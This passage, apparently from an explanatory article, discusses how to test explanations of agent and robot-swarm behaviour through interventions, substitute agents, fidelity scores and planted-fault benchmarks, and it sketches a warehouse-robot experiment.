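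For a group, even a fairly high score can be misleading. Suppose an engineer explains the two-agree rule incorrectly and builds a substitute that copies the first of the two robots it looks at. With 55% of the swarm at site A, the substitute makes the same decision as the original about 75% of the time. But the substitute in effect follows the copy-one rule, so a swarm of substitutes gathers at A far less reliably than the original swarm. The engineer therefore has to replace all the robots and compare the whole group's behaviour.

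If the substitutes behave differently from the originals, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Matching group behaviour doesn't confirm the explanation, because other rules may fit just as well, as with the two-agree and majority rules.

### Testing whether an intervention has the claimed effect

Past use of saliency maps shows why explanations need testing by intervention. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers about trained agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental support.

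Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations using agents trained on Atari games. They changed the state of the game rather than blurring or masking pixels, which can produce images that the game would never show.

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the wall to the left, the highlight on the gap weakened, and when they moved it to the right, the highlight grew stronger.
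- In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to the displayed score harmed the agent's play to different degrees, while the highlight stayed almost the same.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to be highlighted more when they were close to the player. Measurements showed practically no such relationship, either in ordinary play or when the researchers moved the enemies.

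Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. In the Breakout test, the researchers measured whether the highlight followed the gap, not whether the agent still aimed at it, so the result is stronger evidence about the map than about the agent. Despite these findings, practice has changed slowly. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers typically make these maps for one agent in a few situations and judge them by eye. It identifies only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically.

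These were all single agents. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested explanations of simulated teams of three to five agents. The agents had to reach separate goals, move through a narrow passage in formation, or find a landmark together. They exchanged messages, and each policy used attention weights to set how much each message counted. The explanations identified the communication links that mattered most.

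To test an explanation, the researchers removed the named links, and separately kept only those links. If $F$ is the policy's output, $G$ the full set of links and $S$ the named ones, they calculated

$$\text{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus S)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(S)|.$$

The first value should be large if the policy depends on the named links, and the second should be small if those links are enough. Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 metre a second with all its messages, at 0.4 without Robot 2's message, and at 0.9 with only that message. For the link to Robot 2, the first value is then 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the second is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. Kailas and colleagues subtract the second from the first to get an overall score, here 0.5.

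Of the three methods compared, GNNExplainer, which searches for the links that carry the most information about the output, generally had the best overall score. Reading off the attention weights did less well. GraphMask, which either keeps a link or drops it completely, tended to do worst.

The researchers then trained new policies with a penalty for spreading attention over many agents. For these policies, attention weights were the best explanation on all three tasks, and performance generally fell little or not at all. How well attention weights explain a policy therefore depends on its training, which the weights alone don't reveal. The retraining objection also applies here, because a good explanation of the new policy doesn't explain the old one.

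Kailas and colleagues measured changes in the agents' immediate outputs. To test an explanation of group behaviour, an engineer would have to cut the links named in it, let the team finish its run, and check whether the robots still get through the passage.

An intervention on a group can also work even if it doesn't target the place where the trouble began. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses of AI agents' failures, giving credit for changes that would have prevented the failure, but notes that such changes need not address the earliest cause. At the crossing, for example, a claim blaming any one of the four robots would pass the test.

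A real cause can also fail the test if another cause would produce the same result on its own, as with the two broken-down robots in one aisle. The engineer may therefore have to try combinations of changes.

### Testing whether a method recovers a planted cause

Researchers who plant a cause know the right answer before they apply an explanation method. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, did this with artificial causal models meant to resemble the steps of an AI agent's run. In one model, two steps interacted to produce the outcome. A method based on Shapley values gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third step almost nothing. The total was 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. For agents trained on Atari games, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) provides a fully known version of the game machine that researchers can use to check explanations.

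*POIROT* (2026) tests more realistic teams. Its benchmark plants faults in two groups of language-model agents, one for clinical rehabilitation and one for financial trading. A method must identify the faulty agents, and its answer counts only if it is right about every agent. In a team of ten, a method that is independently right about each agent 90% of the time would get the whole team right only about 35% of the time.

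Tests with planted faults favour methods that look for something broken. Such a method might find every faulty sensor and still fail to explain what happens at the crossing, where all four robots work properly. A planted fault may also not have caused the group's behaviour, since the aisle can jam for another reason. Researchers therefore have to run the same group without the fault and confirm that its behaviour changes.

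### A decisive test on a robot group

Researchers have carried out parts of such a test on robots. Bjerknes disabled the motors of physical robots and measured the effect on the swarm. Millard planted faults in simulated robots and had their neighbours detect them. More recent work includes *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) and *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025). Besides identifying the faulty robot, an explanation of a group failure has to establish whether the fault caused the failure and how its effects spread.

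One possible design uses 20 physical warehouse robots that stop and ask for help when their confidence falls below 0.5. In some runs, the experimenters secretly raise this limit to 0.8 on three robots, which then stop so often that traffic comes to a standstill. The investigators receive the robots' records and a simulator, but don't know which of these conditions applies:

| Hidden condition | Correct answer |
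|---|---|
| Three robots have the raised limit | Those robots, their limit, and how their stops held up the others |
| Two robots have faults that stall the group only in combination | Both faults and how they combine |
| One robot misreports its battery level, which affects no decision, and the group jams in a narrow aisle | The loop of waiting robots; the battery fault is harmless |
| Every robot works properly, and the group jams anyway | The loop of waiting robots |

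The last two conditions help detect methods that treat whatever looks unusual as the cause. The experimenters would also score a simple rule, such as choosing the robots that stood still longest, to show how much a method improves on it.

The investigators have to name the robots, the internal variable and the interaction that spread the problem, and predict how often the group will stall once someone corrects that variable. The experimenters then correct the variable in one set of runs and make an irrelevant change in another. If the group stalls in 60% of runs with the fault and 10% without it, 30 runs of each kind would show a clear difference, with about 18 stalls after the irrelevant change and 3 after the right correction. The experimenters could also build substitute robots from the explanation and check whether they stall under the same conditions.

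Finally, operators who know nothing about the planted faults try to repair the group. Some receive the true explanation, some only the raw records, and some a false explanation that is just as long and plausible. If the false explanation helps as much as the true one, the true explanation's accuracy can't be the reason it helps.
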